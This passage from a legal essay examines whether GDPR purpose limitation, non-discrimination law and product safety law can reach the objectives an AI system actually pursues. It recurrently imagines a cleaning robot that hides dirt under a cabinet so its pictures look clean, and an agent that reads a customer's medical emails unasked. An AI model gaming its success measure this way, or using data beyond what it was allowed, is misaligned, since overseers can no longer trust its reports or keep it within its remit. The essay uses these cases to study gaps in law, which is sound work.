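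The experts asked for explanations of AI decisions almost six years before this judgment, so they cannot have copied the right in the form the Court gave it. Their requirement is also broader, since it would cover why the robot drove to the cabinet, which involves nobody's personal data. But the judgment gives CK a right she can enforce.

### Correct records and correct predictions

In the GDPR, accuracy is a property of personal data. If Dun & Bradstreet had stored the wrong date of birth for CK, it would have had to correct it. The Court held in her case that the right of access exists partly so that people can check for such errors. The experts used "accuracy" to mean how often a system's classifications, predictions or decisions are right. An agency could hold entirely accurate data about CK and still predict badly whether she would pay her bill.

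The two meanings overlap somewhat. Recital 71, which the Court quoted in the SCHUFA judgment, calls on controllers to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures for profiling and to minimise the risk of errors. The Court also treated CK's credit profile as personal data that the agency had generated itself, so a lawyer could argue that the profile must be accurate too. But it is hard to know what accuracy would mean for a single probability. If the agency gives someone an 80 per cent chance of paying and she fails to pay, that does not prove the score wrong. Engineers measure the accuracy of predictions over many cases, for example by checking whether about 800 of 1,000 people with that score did pay. The experts' concept of accuracy comes from this practice and has little in common with the GDPR principle beyond the name.

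Neither concept would cover what is wrong with the robot that moves dirt under the cabinet. Its records about the nurses might all be correct, and its image classifier might be right every time it labels a picture "clean", because the floor in the picture is clean once the dirt is under the cabinet.

### "GDPR mimesis"

Papakonstantinou and De Hert, two law professors in Brussels, believe the GDPR has influenced how the EU now writes technology law in general. They call this imitation "GDPR mimesis" and count a law as an example only if it meets three conditions. Its definitions must resemble the GDPR's, with one actor making the decisions and others affected by them. Its principles and specific rules must also resemble the GDPR's, and it must set up a similar system of public authorities. They require all three because many unrelated laws have, for instance, an authority of their own.

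They find that the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act resembles data protection law in its actors, rules and supervisory bodies. The "provider" of an AI system takes the place of the data controller, with importers and distributors between it and the "users". The similar rules include an exemption for private use, certification, a register of systems, mandatory EU representatives for foreign companies and, perhaps most importantly, accountability. Like data protection law, the draft also provides for national supervisory authorities and a European board.

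The definitions are the weakest part of this evidence. Importers and distributors are standard roles in product law, and the Commission openly modelled the draft on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for regulating products. Papakonstantinou and De Hert concede the outward similarity but reply that this framework imposes no principle of accountability and has nothing like the AI board. The draft defined a "user" as whoever operated the system under their own authority, such as a bank that buys a score. It had no role for the person being scored, who would correspond to the individual the GDPR protects. Papakonstantinou and De Hert acknowledge that the draft gave users no rights, which they call a most notable difference from the GDPR.

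They also report that two other laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, imitate the GDPR only partly, borrowing at most its system of supervision. They attribute this to path dependency, since these laws continued an older directive on electronic commerce. They explain the cases of strong imitation by arguing that the GDPR offers a ready model for any law meant to protect individuals from technology. They consider such imitation harmful, partly because one company may end up with a different title and overlapping duties under each law.

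The final AI Act, which came two years after their article, supports their thesis better than the draft did. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation from an organisation that uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions about them. It applies to decisions that produce legal effects or similarly significantly affect a person, a formula taken almost word for word from Article 22 of the GDPR. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 86 does not require the organisation to find out what goal the system was pursuing.

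## Whose purposes does the GDPR's purpose limitation rule bind?

Purpose limitation applies to the controller's purposes, and an AI system counts only as a tool for achieving them. Of all the GDPR's principles, it looks most like a goal requirement, because anyone who applies it has to establish what an activity is for, but that purpose is always the controller's reason for using the data.

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR (Regulation (EU) 2016/679), a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Further processing for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest counts as compatible if the controller takes suitable safeguards. Other principles depend on this one. For example, how much data a controller may collect and how long it may keep them depend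 on its purposes.

### What counts as a purpose

The fullest official explanation of the rule is *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of national data protection authorities. It interprets the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR kept the wording of the rule almost unchanged. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, still cites the opinion.

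A purpose is *specified* if it is detailed enough to show which uses it covers. The Working Party thought that "marketing purposes", "future research" and "improving users' experience" would usually be too vague. How much detail is needed depends on the circumstances. A boutique that sends a paper catalogue to 200 customers can describe its purpose in a sentence, whereas a large online retailer that analyses its customers to target advertisements must also disclose the criteria it uses to profile them. In either case, the controller must decide on the purpose by the time it collects the data.

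To make a purpose *explicit*, the controller must state it clearly enough that its staff, the authorities and the people concerned all understand it the same way. A *legitimate* purpose must comply with the law as a whole, including employment, consumer protection and non-discrimination law. A retailer that wanted to charge people more because of their ethnic origin would fail this condition even if it stated that purpose openly. Of the three conditions, only legitimacy concerns the content of a purpose, and its standards come from other laws.

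The Working Party also foresaw that controllers might state one purpose and pursue another. In that case, it wanted authorities to reconstruct the actual purpose from the facts and judge the controller by it. An engineer who suspects that a robot is not really cleaning also compares a declared aim with what happens, but the authorities are looking for the aims of the people behind the data processing.

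### When a controller wants to use data for something else

The GDPR allows a change of purpose under narrow conditions, chiefly the compatibility test (Funta and Kohlenz, 2026). The Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR would have let controllers use data even for incompatible purposes if they had a new legal ground, such as a contract. The Working Party objected and recommended that legislators instead list the factors relevant to compatibility.

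The final Article 6(4) contains such a list, which is not exhaustive. A controller must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data (especially its relationship with the people concerned), the nature of the data, the possible consequences for those people, and whether appropriate safeguards exist. A controller can skip the test if the person has consented to the new use or if a law that meets certain conditions permits it.

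Courts have applied the test to ordinary cases. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects' data and GDPR*, an Irish court consulted the 2013 opinion when an employer had used security camera recordings in disciplinary proceedings. The court found that discipline was a different purpose from security. The cameras had worked the same way throughout, and only the employer's purpose for the recordings had changed.

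The CJEU's *Case C-77/21* (2022) is closer to AI development because it concerned a company that had copied customer data into a second database to run tests and correct errors. The court held that purpose limitation does not rule out such copying if it is compatible with the purposes for which the company first collected the data. Using customer data to build or repair software is therefore subject to this compatibility test and may pass it.

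### Why the purpose has to be a person's

Article 4(7) of the GDPR defines the controller as the person or body that "determines the purposes and means of the processing of personal data". Purposes are why someone processes the data, and means are how they do it, including the software they use.

A hospital whose cleaning robot photographs the corridors to find dirt must choose this purpose before the robot takes its first picture, and must be able to show the data protection authority that it keeps to that purpose. The robot can do neither, and it has no purposes in the legal sense, because only a person, company, public authority or similar body can be a controller. This holds even if the robot's behaviour reliably works towards pictures that look clean. That behaviour is part of the means of processing, and the hospital is responsible for it.

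Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a person or organisation that processes data on a controller's behalf is treated as a controller for any processing whose purposes it decides itself. If the hospital hired a company to store the pictures and the company began selling them to advertisers, the company would be the controller for those sales and take on all the duties of that role. The rule applies only to people and organisations, so nobody acquires new duties when the robot starts hiding dirt.

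The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. The new Article 8A, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Art. 8A GDPR Purpose limitation*, describes the original purpose as "the purpose for which the controller collected the data". This ties the purpose to the controller more explicitly than the European text does.

Legislators attributed every purpose to a person or organisation so that somebody always has to answer for how data is used. If software could have purposes of its own in law, a company might blame its software for any use of data that the authorities found objectionable. The drawback is that the law has no term for an aim that nobody chose.

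### A retailer changes the training objective

Several of the Working Party's examples concern shops. In one, a customer orders a weekly box of organic vegetables from an online retailer, who collects her address and bank details and records her purchases. The retailer can use her address every week to deliver the box, but he cannot assume that he may use her purchase history to send her personalised offers, for instance for organic dairy products.

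Suppose he trains a model on all his customers' past orders to choose these offers. The training objective is to maximise the share of offers that customers accept. The new purpose is fairly close to the old one, since he would be offering food to people who buy food from him. They probably expect some advertising, though perhaps not that he will train a model on their orders. Data about vegetables are mostly harmless, and the worst likely consequence is unwanted mail. As safeguards, he could remove names before training and let people refuse.

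On these facts, the training itself might well pass the test, particularly if the retailer uses the results only to study general trends. The Working Party called this "functional separation", meaning that nobody uses the data to make decisions about particular individuals. It was stricter about companies that analyse or predict individual customers' preferences and act on the results, saying that they would almost always need opt-in consent. The retailer should therefore get his customers' opt-in consent before the model chooses offers for each of them.

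Now suppose he changes only the training objective, so that the model maximises each customer's monthly spending. The data, the letters and the privacy notice stay the same.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | Trained to get offers accepted | Trained to increase spending |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since food customers receive food offers | The same, if the retailer's reasons have not changed |
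| Context | Customers expect some offers | The same, though customers might be more surprised if they knew |
| Nature of the data | Food purchases, mostly harmless | The same |
| Possible consequences | Unwanted offers | Possibly worse, if the model learns to pick out people who overspend |
| Safeguards | Names removed, right to refuse | The same |

The training objective is not one of the five factors, but changing it can alter the legal answer in two ways. The retailer may have changed it because he now wants to get as much money as possible out of his customers. His actual purpose would then be different, and the new objective would be good evidence of this. Or he may still only want to send suitable offers and have picked the new objective because spending is easy to measure. The change then matters to the extent that it makes the consequences worse or the use more surprising.

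The Working Party came close to judging an objective when it compared two other retailers. A department store used secret software to predict from purchases which customers were pregnant, and a teenager's father learned of her pregnancy after she received the resulting advertisements. A gardening chain sent a customer a discount on a lawnmower just as her old one was wearing out. She had opted in and could read how the company chose its offers. Both companies were profiling customers for marketing, but the Working Party found strong signs of incompatibility in the first case and far fewer problems in the second. It wrote that the key differences were "in the way in which the algorithms are designed".

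So an authority can take the design of an algorithm into account even if the general purpose is the same. But the Working Party judged the design by whether it met people's reasonable expectations or was unfair to them. The Working Party assumed that someone had designed the algorithm to do what it did, and that the company could disclose its criteria.

That assumption fails if the model learns something the retailer did not intend. Suppose he keeps the first objective, and the model learns that customers who have recently stopped ordering wine are especially likely to accept an offer for it. Its behaviour then works towards getting people to drink again, although the retailer's purpose is still to send offers that people like. An authority that noticed the pattern could object to the consequences or find the processing unfair. But the retailer has not broken the purpose limitation rule merely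 because the system's goals differ from his.

### Regulators on the purposes of AI models

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB how the GDPR applies to AI models trained on personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) distinguishes a development phase from a deployment phase, which may have the same purpose or different ones. Even if a developer does not yet know every use of its model, the Board expects it to describe the type of model, its expected functions and the context. The context might include whether the developer intends to sell the model, or whether it is for research or commercial use.

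Companies that rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal ground must also describe those interests precisely. The EDPB accepts that developing a chatbot to assist users, or a system to detect fraud, may qualify. A company may not use personal data on this ground if it could achieve its aim just as well with a model that involves no personal data.

All this concerns what the company wants the model to be able to do. The EDPB describes training as the stage at which models "learn from data to perform their intended task". That simplification is reasonable in an opinion about personal data, but it leaves out models that learn something else, such as the wine offers.

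The EDPB did want data protection authorities to examine the training process for one purpose, to judge whether anyone could extract personal data from the finished model. It wanted them to look at the developer's methods, including differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result, and at how the developer tested the model against attacks. The EDPB did not analyse compatibility, impact assessments or data protection by design in this opinion, although it noted that all three may be important for AI models.

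Purpose limitation is difficult to apply to general-purpose models because their developers want them to do many things. The French authority, the CNIL, accepts a purpose that names the type of system and its technically feasible functions, such as a language model that can translate and summarise texts. It considers "developing a generative AI model" too vague on its own. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office treats developing a generative model and building an application on it as separate purposes. Neither authority accepts "AI" as a purpose, but a list of functions does not show what a system will work towards when it performs them.

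AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, make the problem harder. In an early report on agents in January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office warned that organisations might define their purposes too broadly in order to accommodate open-ended tasks. Suppose a travel company uses an agent to book a customer's trip, and the agent, without being told to, reads her medical emails to work out which seat she would prefer. Under the definition of a controller, the company would normally be responsible for that choice, even if it found out only afterwards.

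### The proposed changes to the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, with one part on the AI Act and another on data law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026). The AI part became law in the summer of 2026, but the part that would amend the GDPR has taken longer. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

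The most disputed provision is Article 88bis. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) relies largely on the Austrian privacy group noyb, which says that companies using or training AI would be presumed to have a legitimate interest that outweighs people's interests. Noyb says they would not need consent, even for chats and posts that people wrote years ago. In Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech*, noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, complains that a use of data that is illegal in a spreadsheet would become legal if an AI agent did it.

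Lewis Silkin describes the change in less alarming terms, as a clarification of the legal basis for AI development. noyb also accuses the member states of narrowing the definition of personal data. However, the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council kept the definition and added a provision on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Both may be partly right, since an added provision can narrow a definition in practice.

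The proposal's effect on purpose limitation is uncertain. The Working Party insisted that a legal ground and a compatible purpose are separate requirements and that a controller must meet both. If the final law changes only the legal ground, a company that trains a model on old chats would still have to show that training is compatible with its reasons for collecting them. noyb fears that processing would become lawful regardless of purpose. Under either reading, the permission would not depend on what the company trains the model to do.

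### Should the limit follow the model?

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier would extend the rule in the opposite direction. In *Updating purpose limitation for AI* (2025), they point to a gap that opens once a company has turned personal data into a model. The EDPB's opinion illustrates this gap. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant, and the GDPR does not apply to operating an anonymous model if this involves no processing of personal data. Even if the developer broke the law during training, the Board thinks this should not affect the lawfulness of later uses once the model is anonymous.

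The vegetable retailer could therefore sell an anonymous version of his model to an insurer, which might use it to guess which applicants drink alcohol. The GDPR would cover the insurer's data about the applicants. But the retailer's customers, whose orders made the guesses possible, could not object that they had given their data only to order vegetables. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would require whoever trains a model to define its purpose, and would restrict the model to that purpose even if it contains no personal data.

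General-purpose models again pose a difficulty for the proposal, because their developers would have to state a purpose so broad that it excludes almost nothing, or give up many harmless uses that they could not foresee. The proposal suits models with a narrow task much better, and the insurance example shows that those models can do harm too.

Another objection is that existing duties already address much of this problem. If the retailer had to carry out an impact assessment under Article 35, he could hardly describe his second model without mentioning that it maximises spending. The Article 25 duty of data protection by design covers the principle of fairness, and the EDPB calls data protection by design an essential safeguard in developing and deploying a model. An authority could use these duties to challenge a training objective that predictably exploits people.

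This argument is convincing for objectives that someone chose, since the retailer can look up what he told the engineers to maximise. It is weaker for the wine offers, because he would have to test the model to find out what it had learned, and Article 35 does not specifically require him to test for that. These duties also would not cover a cleaning robot that works in empty rooms.

Purpose limits on models would not close this gap either, because the developer would still declare the purpose and the limit would bind the people who use the model. A hospital that used its robot only to clean floors would comply even if the robot pushed dirt under the cabinet. But the developer would have to write down a purpose for the model itself, and testers could compare the robot's behaviour with that purpose.

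## Does non-discrimination law test an AI system's results or its objectives?

Non-discrimination law mostly tests an AI system's results, but it can also lead a court to examine the system's training objective. If a hiring program selects far fewer women than men, the difference alone can oblige the employer to justify the program, whatever its engineers trained it to do. The employer then has to explain what it wanted to achieve and why it did not use a less harmful method. One such method may be to train the program to predict something else. If the program treats all protected groups alike, a court has no reason to examine the objective.

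### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

The EU directives distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as age or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means. Direct discrimination is lawful only under a few narrow exceptions.

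The Greek police academy once accepted only applicants who were at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule was the same for both sexes but excluded far more women than men, among them Marie-Eleni Kalliri, who was 1.68 metres tall. In 2017 the CJEU accepted that a police force may want physically fit officers, but doubted that a height requirement was a good way to find them, since some police work takes little strength. It suggested that the academy could test physical ability instead. The same reasoning could apply to an AI system's training objective, which, like height in this case, is a measurable quantity that stands in for something an organisation wants.

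In cases of direct discrimination, courts look at the criterion behind a decision. A Dutch training centre thought Elisabeth Dekker was the most suitable applicant for a job but refused to hire her because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover her sick pay. Although the centre wanted to save money, the CJEU held in 1990 that the refusal was direct discrimination, because only women can become pregnant, and that Dekker did not have to prove fault.

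The reasons behind a practice can also matter. A Bulgarian electricity company mounted its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and under two metres elsewhere. The court held in 2015 that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin.

If a company trains a model to predict how many days each applicant will be absent, and the model learns to mark down pregnant women, this would probably count as direct discrimination under the *Dekker* judgment, even though nobody intended it. To establish this, a court would have to look inside the system to find out which criterion the model used. But the criterion is only a means of making predictions, and marking down pregnant women would be just as unlawful if the engineers had trained the model to predict sales.

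Employers cannot easily defend themselves by saying that they do not understand their own methods. In a 1989 case, the Danish company Danfoss had paid individual supplements in a way that its staff could not follow. The CJEU held that if women earn less on average and the pay system is wholly opaque, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. An employer that relies on an opaque model could face the same burden of proof.

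### Griggs and the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, has a similar pair of concepts. *Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination, and *disparate impact* is the harsher effect of a neutral practice on a protected group. The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high school diploma and general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than White workers, and the company had not shown that the requirements were related to the work. The Court did not require proof of a racist motive, because Congress had directed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

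Congress later wrote the test into the statute. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) sets out its steps. The plaintiff must identify a particular practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. An employer that shows this still loses if the plaintiff can point to a less discriminatory alternative.

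In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted guidelines for measuring disparities between groups. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 1978).

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a program selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42, and their ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Since this is below 0.80, the agencies would generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. If the program had selected 48 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80, and it would have passed.

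The 0.80 threshold is only a rule of thumb. A small firm that hires six of ten men and four of ten women has a ratio of 0.67, but one more woman would raise it to 0.83, so agencies can disregard the difference as statistically insignificant. A ratio above 0.80 can still count against an employer if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The agencies also usually leave the components of a selection process alone if the process as a whole has no adverse impact. They could therefore miss a biased program if later interviews evened out the selection rates.

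### The same people, a different objective

Suppose engineers trained the program to predict how long each applicant would stay with the company, then retrained it to predict supervisors' ratings, and it selected the same 102 people. The ratio would still be 0.70, because it depends only on how many people applied and how many were selected. It would also be 0.70 if the engineers had trained the program to prefer applicants who seemed unlikely to join a trade union and it had selected the same people.

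The employer's defence can depend on the program's scores rather than its objective. Under the guidelines, the employer has to validate the program, for instance by showing that its scores correlate with important elements of job performance. Such a study only compares scores with later performance, so if both versions give every applicant the same score, the correlation is the same too. A study of "construct validity" comes closer to the objective, because the employer must identify the characteristic that the program measures and show that it matters for the job.

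The guidelines' provision on alternatives can apply directly to a system's objective. If two procedures are substantially equally valid and serve the employer's legitimate interests, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. A validity study should include a search for such alternatives, and training the same program on a different objective is an obvious way to produce one.

### Why a program cannot pass every fairness test

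Computer scientists have their own measures of fairness. Let D = 1 mean that the program selects someone, and Y = 1 that the person would do the job well. P(D = 1 | men) is then the share of men whom the program selects. *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | men) = P(D = 1 | women)

The four-fifths rule is a looser version of this, as it tolerates a ratio down to 0.80. *Equalised odds*, as *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* defines it, requires equal true positive and false positive rates. This means that suitable men and suitable women must have the same chance of selection, and so must unsuitable men and unsuitable women:

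P(D = 1 | Y = y, men) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, women), for y = 1 and y = 0

The two measures conflict when the groups contain different shares of suitable people. Suppose 60 of the 100 men and 42 of the 100 women would do the job well, perhaps because women had fewer chances to train for it. A program that selects exactly those people satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity, and it fails the four-fifths rule. Selecting 51 people from each group would satisfy demographic parity, but the program would have to reject nine suitable men and accept nine unsuitable women, which violates equalised odds.

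A third measure, *calibration*, requires a score to mean the same for every group. In the simplest version, selected women should be suitable as often as selected men. Suppose the program selects 80 per cent of suitable and 20 per cent of unsuitable applicants in both groups, so that it satisfies equalised odds. It picks 48 suitable and 8 unsuitable men, but about 34 suitable and 12 unsuitable women. About 86 per cent of the selected men are suitable, compared with 74 per cent of the selected women. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that risk scores cannot avoid this kind of conflict unless the groups have equal shares of suitable people or the predictions are perfect.

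None of these formulas contains the training objective, but equalised odds and calibration both depend on Y, the outcome that someone has chosen to count as correct.

### A health program that predicted costs

US hospitals use commercial programs to decide which patients should receive extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these programs assess roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had access to its inputs, predictions and training objective, which outside researchers rarely get.

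The team examined data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The program gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 per cent for extra help, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The program did not use race as an input.

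The researchers traced the gap to the training objective. The manufacturer had trained the program to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, assuming that sicker people cost more. This is broadly true, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers mention several possible reasons, including difficulty reaching care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients.

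The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The program was well calibrated for cost but not for illness. Researchers call this problem label bias, because the "label" is the answer a program learns to predict.

To test the explanation, the team trained three new models on the same data in the same way and changed only what they predicted. The table shows the results for the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

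| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was best at finding what it had learned to predict, but these differences were modest, while the share of Black patients nearly doubled. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the original threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients nearest the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real program has to predict, so 46.5 per cent is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what retraining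 would achieve.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the care programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2 per cent. The doctors provided human oversight as the expert group's list describes it, but they were working from a score that already favoured the wrong patients.

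The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The new objective is also a proxy, and Obermeyer and colleagues concede that no single measure captures health precisely.

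### Would a discrimination claim have found the problem?

A count of selections would not have revealed the disadvantage to Black patients. They made up about 12 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those whom the program identified automatically, so it selected them at a higher rate than White patients. The four-fifths rule applies only to employment, but by that standard the program would have seemed to disadvantage White patients, whose selection rate was less than two thirds of the rate for Black patients. The disadvantage to Black patients appears only in a comparison of equally ill patients, which requires first deciding that illness, not cost, is the right outcome.

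Validation might not have caught the problem either. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the program would have passed conventional validity checks, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. Searching for alternatives to cost would have worked better. This need not require much data, since *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the AEquity tool could pick the least biased of the three outcomes from small samples, in a test that began with 1,024 patients.

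Suppose a European hospital used the same program and a Black patient sued. The EU directive on racial equality covers healthcare, so she could argue that a neutral criterion, predicted cost, put Black patients at a particular disadvantage. The hospital would have a legitimate aim, to help the people who need it most, but it would struggle to show that predicting cost was necessary, because the same data could be used to predict illness, which would serve that aim better. The hospital would probably lose for much the same reason as the Greek police academy, and the court would in effect have rejected the program's training objective.

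In such a case, the objective would matter as the means the hospital chose. The program worked towards accurate predictions of cost, as its makers intended, and their mistake was choosing that objective. A court would consider a goal that a system had picked up by accident only if it led to unequal results or the use of a forbidden criterion, so the cleaning robot that hides dirt in every ward would give nobody a discrimination claim.

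### "The variability of AI results"

The December 2018 draft of the European guidelines includes the part of non-discrimination law that concerns results and omits most of the rest. The High-Level Expert Group on AI defined discrimination as "the variability of AI results between individuals or groups of people". The variability had to come from exploiting, intentionally or not, differences in characteristics such as ethnicity, gender or age, and be capable of harming those people. Apart from its reference to the EU directive, the entry does not mention legitimate aims or less harmful alternatives, the parts of the legal test that can apply to a system's objective.

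The only aims the entry mentions are those of people. The experts warned that people who control algorithms might deliberately seek discriminatory outcomes. They attributed unintentional discrimination to problems such as biased or incomplete data and bad governance, and wanted developers to identify possible bias early. Under data governance, they wanted developers to remove biases from data before training or correct for them during training.

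The problem with the health program was the decision to predict cost, so a developer who checked its cost records for gaps and errors could have found nothing wrong. The experts could not have known of the study, which appeared six months after their final guidelines, but Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst had described in 2016 how the choice of what a program predicts can lead to discrimination. The experts had also considered this choice in their draft, where they wrote under explicability that people may request evidence of "the discovery or prediction sought by an AI system". A patient could have used such a request to learn that the program predicted cost, but the draft contains no standard for deciding whether it should.

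### Bias in data under the AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act makes the experts' concern with data a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. They must examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose.

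Besides the quality of the records, the article covers the assumptions behind them. Providers must have suitable practices for formulating assumptions, particularly about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. If the health program counted as high-risk, its maker would have to state its assumption that cost represents need, and an auditor could challenge it. This requirement is closer to the source of the bias than anything in the draft's entry on non-discrimination, but it still concerns what the data represent and would not oblige the maker to find out what the finished system works towards.

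Finding such a bias also requires information that data protection law restricts. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and White patients only because the hospital had recorded their race. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about ethnic origin and health, so Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

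### The American retreat from testing results

The US federal government has been abandoning disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against its use in civil rights enforcement. Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Justice Department opinion issued on 9 June 2026. The department considers the EEOC's approach unconstitutional to the extent that it makes employers liable for effects alone, partly because employers may take race into account to avoid claims. In its view, unequal results may serve only as evidence that helps identify intentional discrimination.

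Other agencies have changed their rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Department of Transportation limited its rules to intentional discrimination in June, and the Department of Labor did the same in July, a step that National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026) links to the executive order. The Department of Education followed later that month, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has also stopped bringing cases based on disparate impact.

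The EEOC has moved in the same direction. Its *Title VII and AI* (2023), published in May of that year, explained how existing rules on adverse impact may apply to AI hiring tools. On 16 October 2026 the agency sent a rule for White House review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, which probably include the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the agency had planned to publish the rule in November, with effect from January 2027. National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal History Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC also voted on 28 October to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records.

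Workers can still sue over disparate impact under Title VII, and several states are strengthening their own rules. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and New Jersey's rules on disparate impact cover automated hiring tools. Some hiring software vendors rely on the four-fifths rule in their bias audits, so the rule may remain in use without the guidelines.

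If the courts adopted the Justice Department's view, judges would look for discriminatory intent behind an employer's unequal results. The makers of the health program had excluded race and had a defensible reason for predicting cost, so a test of intent would probably have cleared them. The choice of objective could still be evidence of intent, for example if an employer refused to use a program it knew was equally effective and disadvantaged fewer people. But judges would not find discrimination if a program disadvantaged one group without anyone meaning it to.

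## Which requirements came from product safety law?

At most one entry on the 2019 list, safety, came from product safety law, but that law later provided the procedure that made most of the list compulsory. The expert group based technical robustness and safety on the ethical principle of preventing harm and cited no product statute for it. Ten months later the Commission proposed checking AI systems much as the EU checks machines and medical devices, and the AI Act adopted that approach for high-risk systems.

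### How a product reaches the European market

Until the 1980s, European legislators often wrote a product's technical details into the law, and it could take them years to agree. In 1985 they switched to a "New Approach", in which the law sets out only what a product must achieve. They reformed it in 2008 as the New Legislative Framework, which covers toys, lifts, medical devices and machines like the hospital's cleaning robot.

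The law for each type of product contains *essential requirements*. For a machine, one is that moving parts must not injure people. The robot's manufacturer could meet it with a guard over the brush, a soft bumper or a sensor that stops the motor.

*Harmonised standards* set out the technical details. The Commission requests them from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which Kaminski and Selbst describe as private bodies governed by EU law. A manufacturer may meet the requirements in its own way, but if it follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is therefore usually cheaper and legally safer.

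Before selling the product, the manufacturer must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that it meets the requirements. For many products, the manufacturer does the tests itself and compiles a technical file. For some riskier ones, it needs a *notified body*, an independent and usually private organisation that a member state has approved for this work. The manufacturer then attaches the *CE mark* to declare that the product complies. Public authorities do not award the mark.

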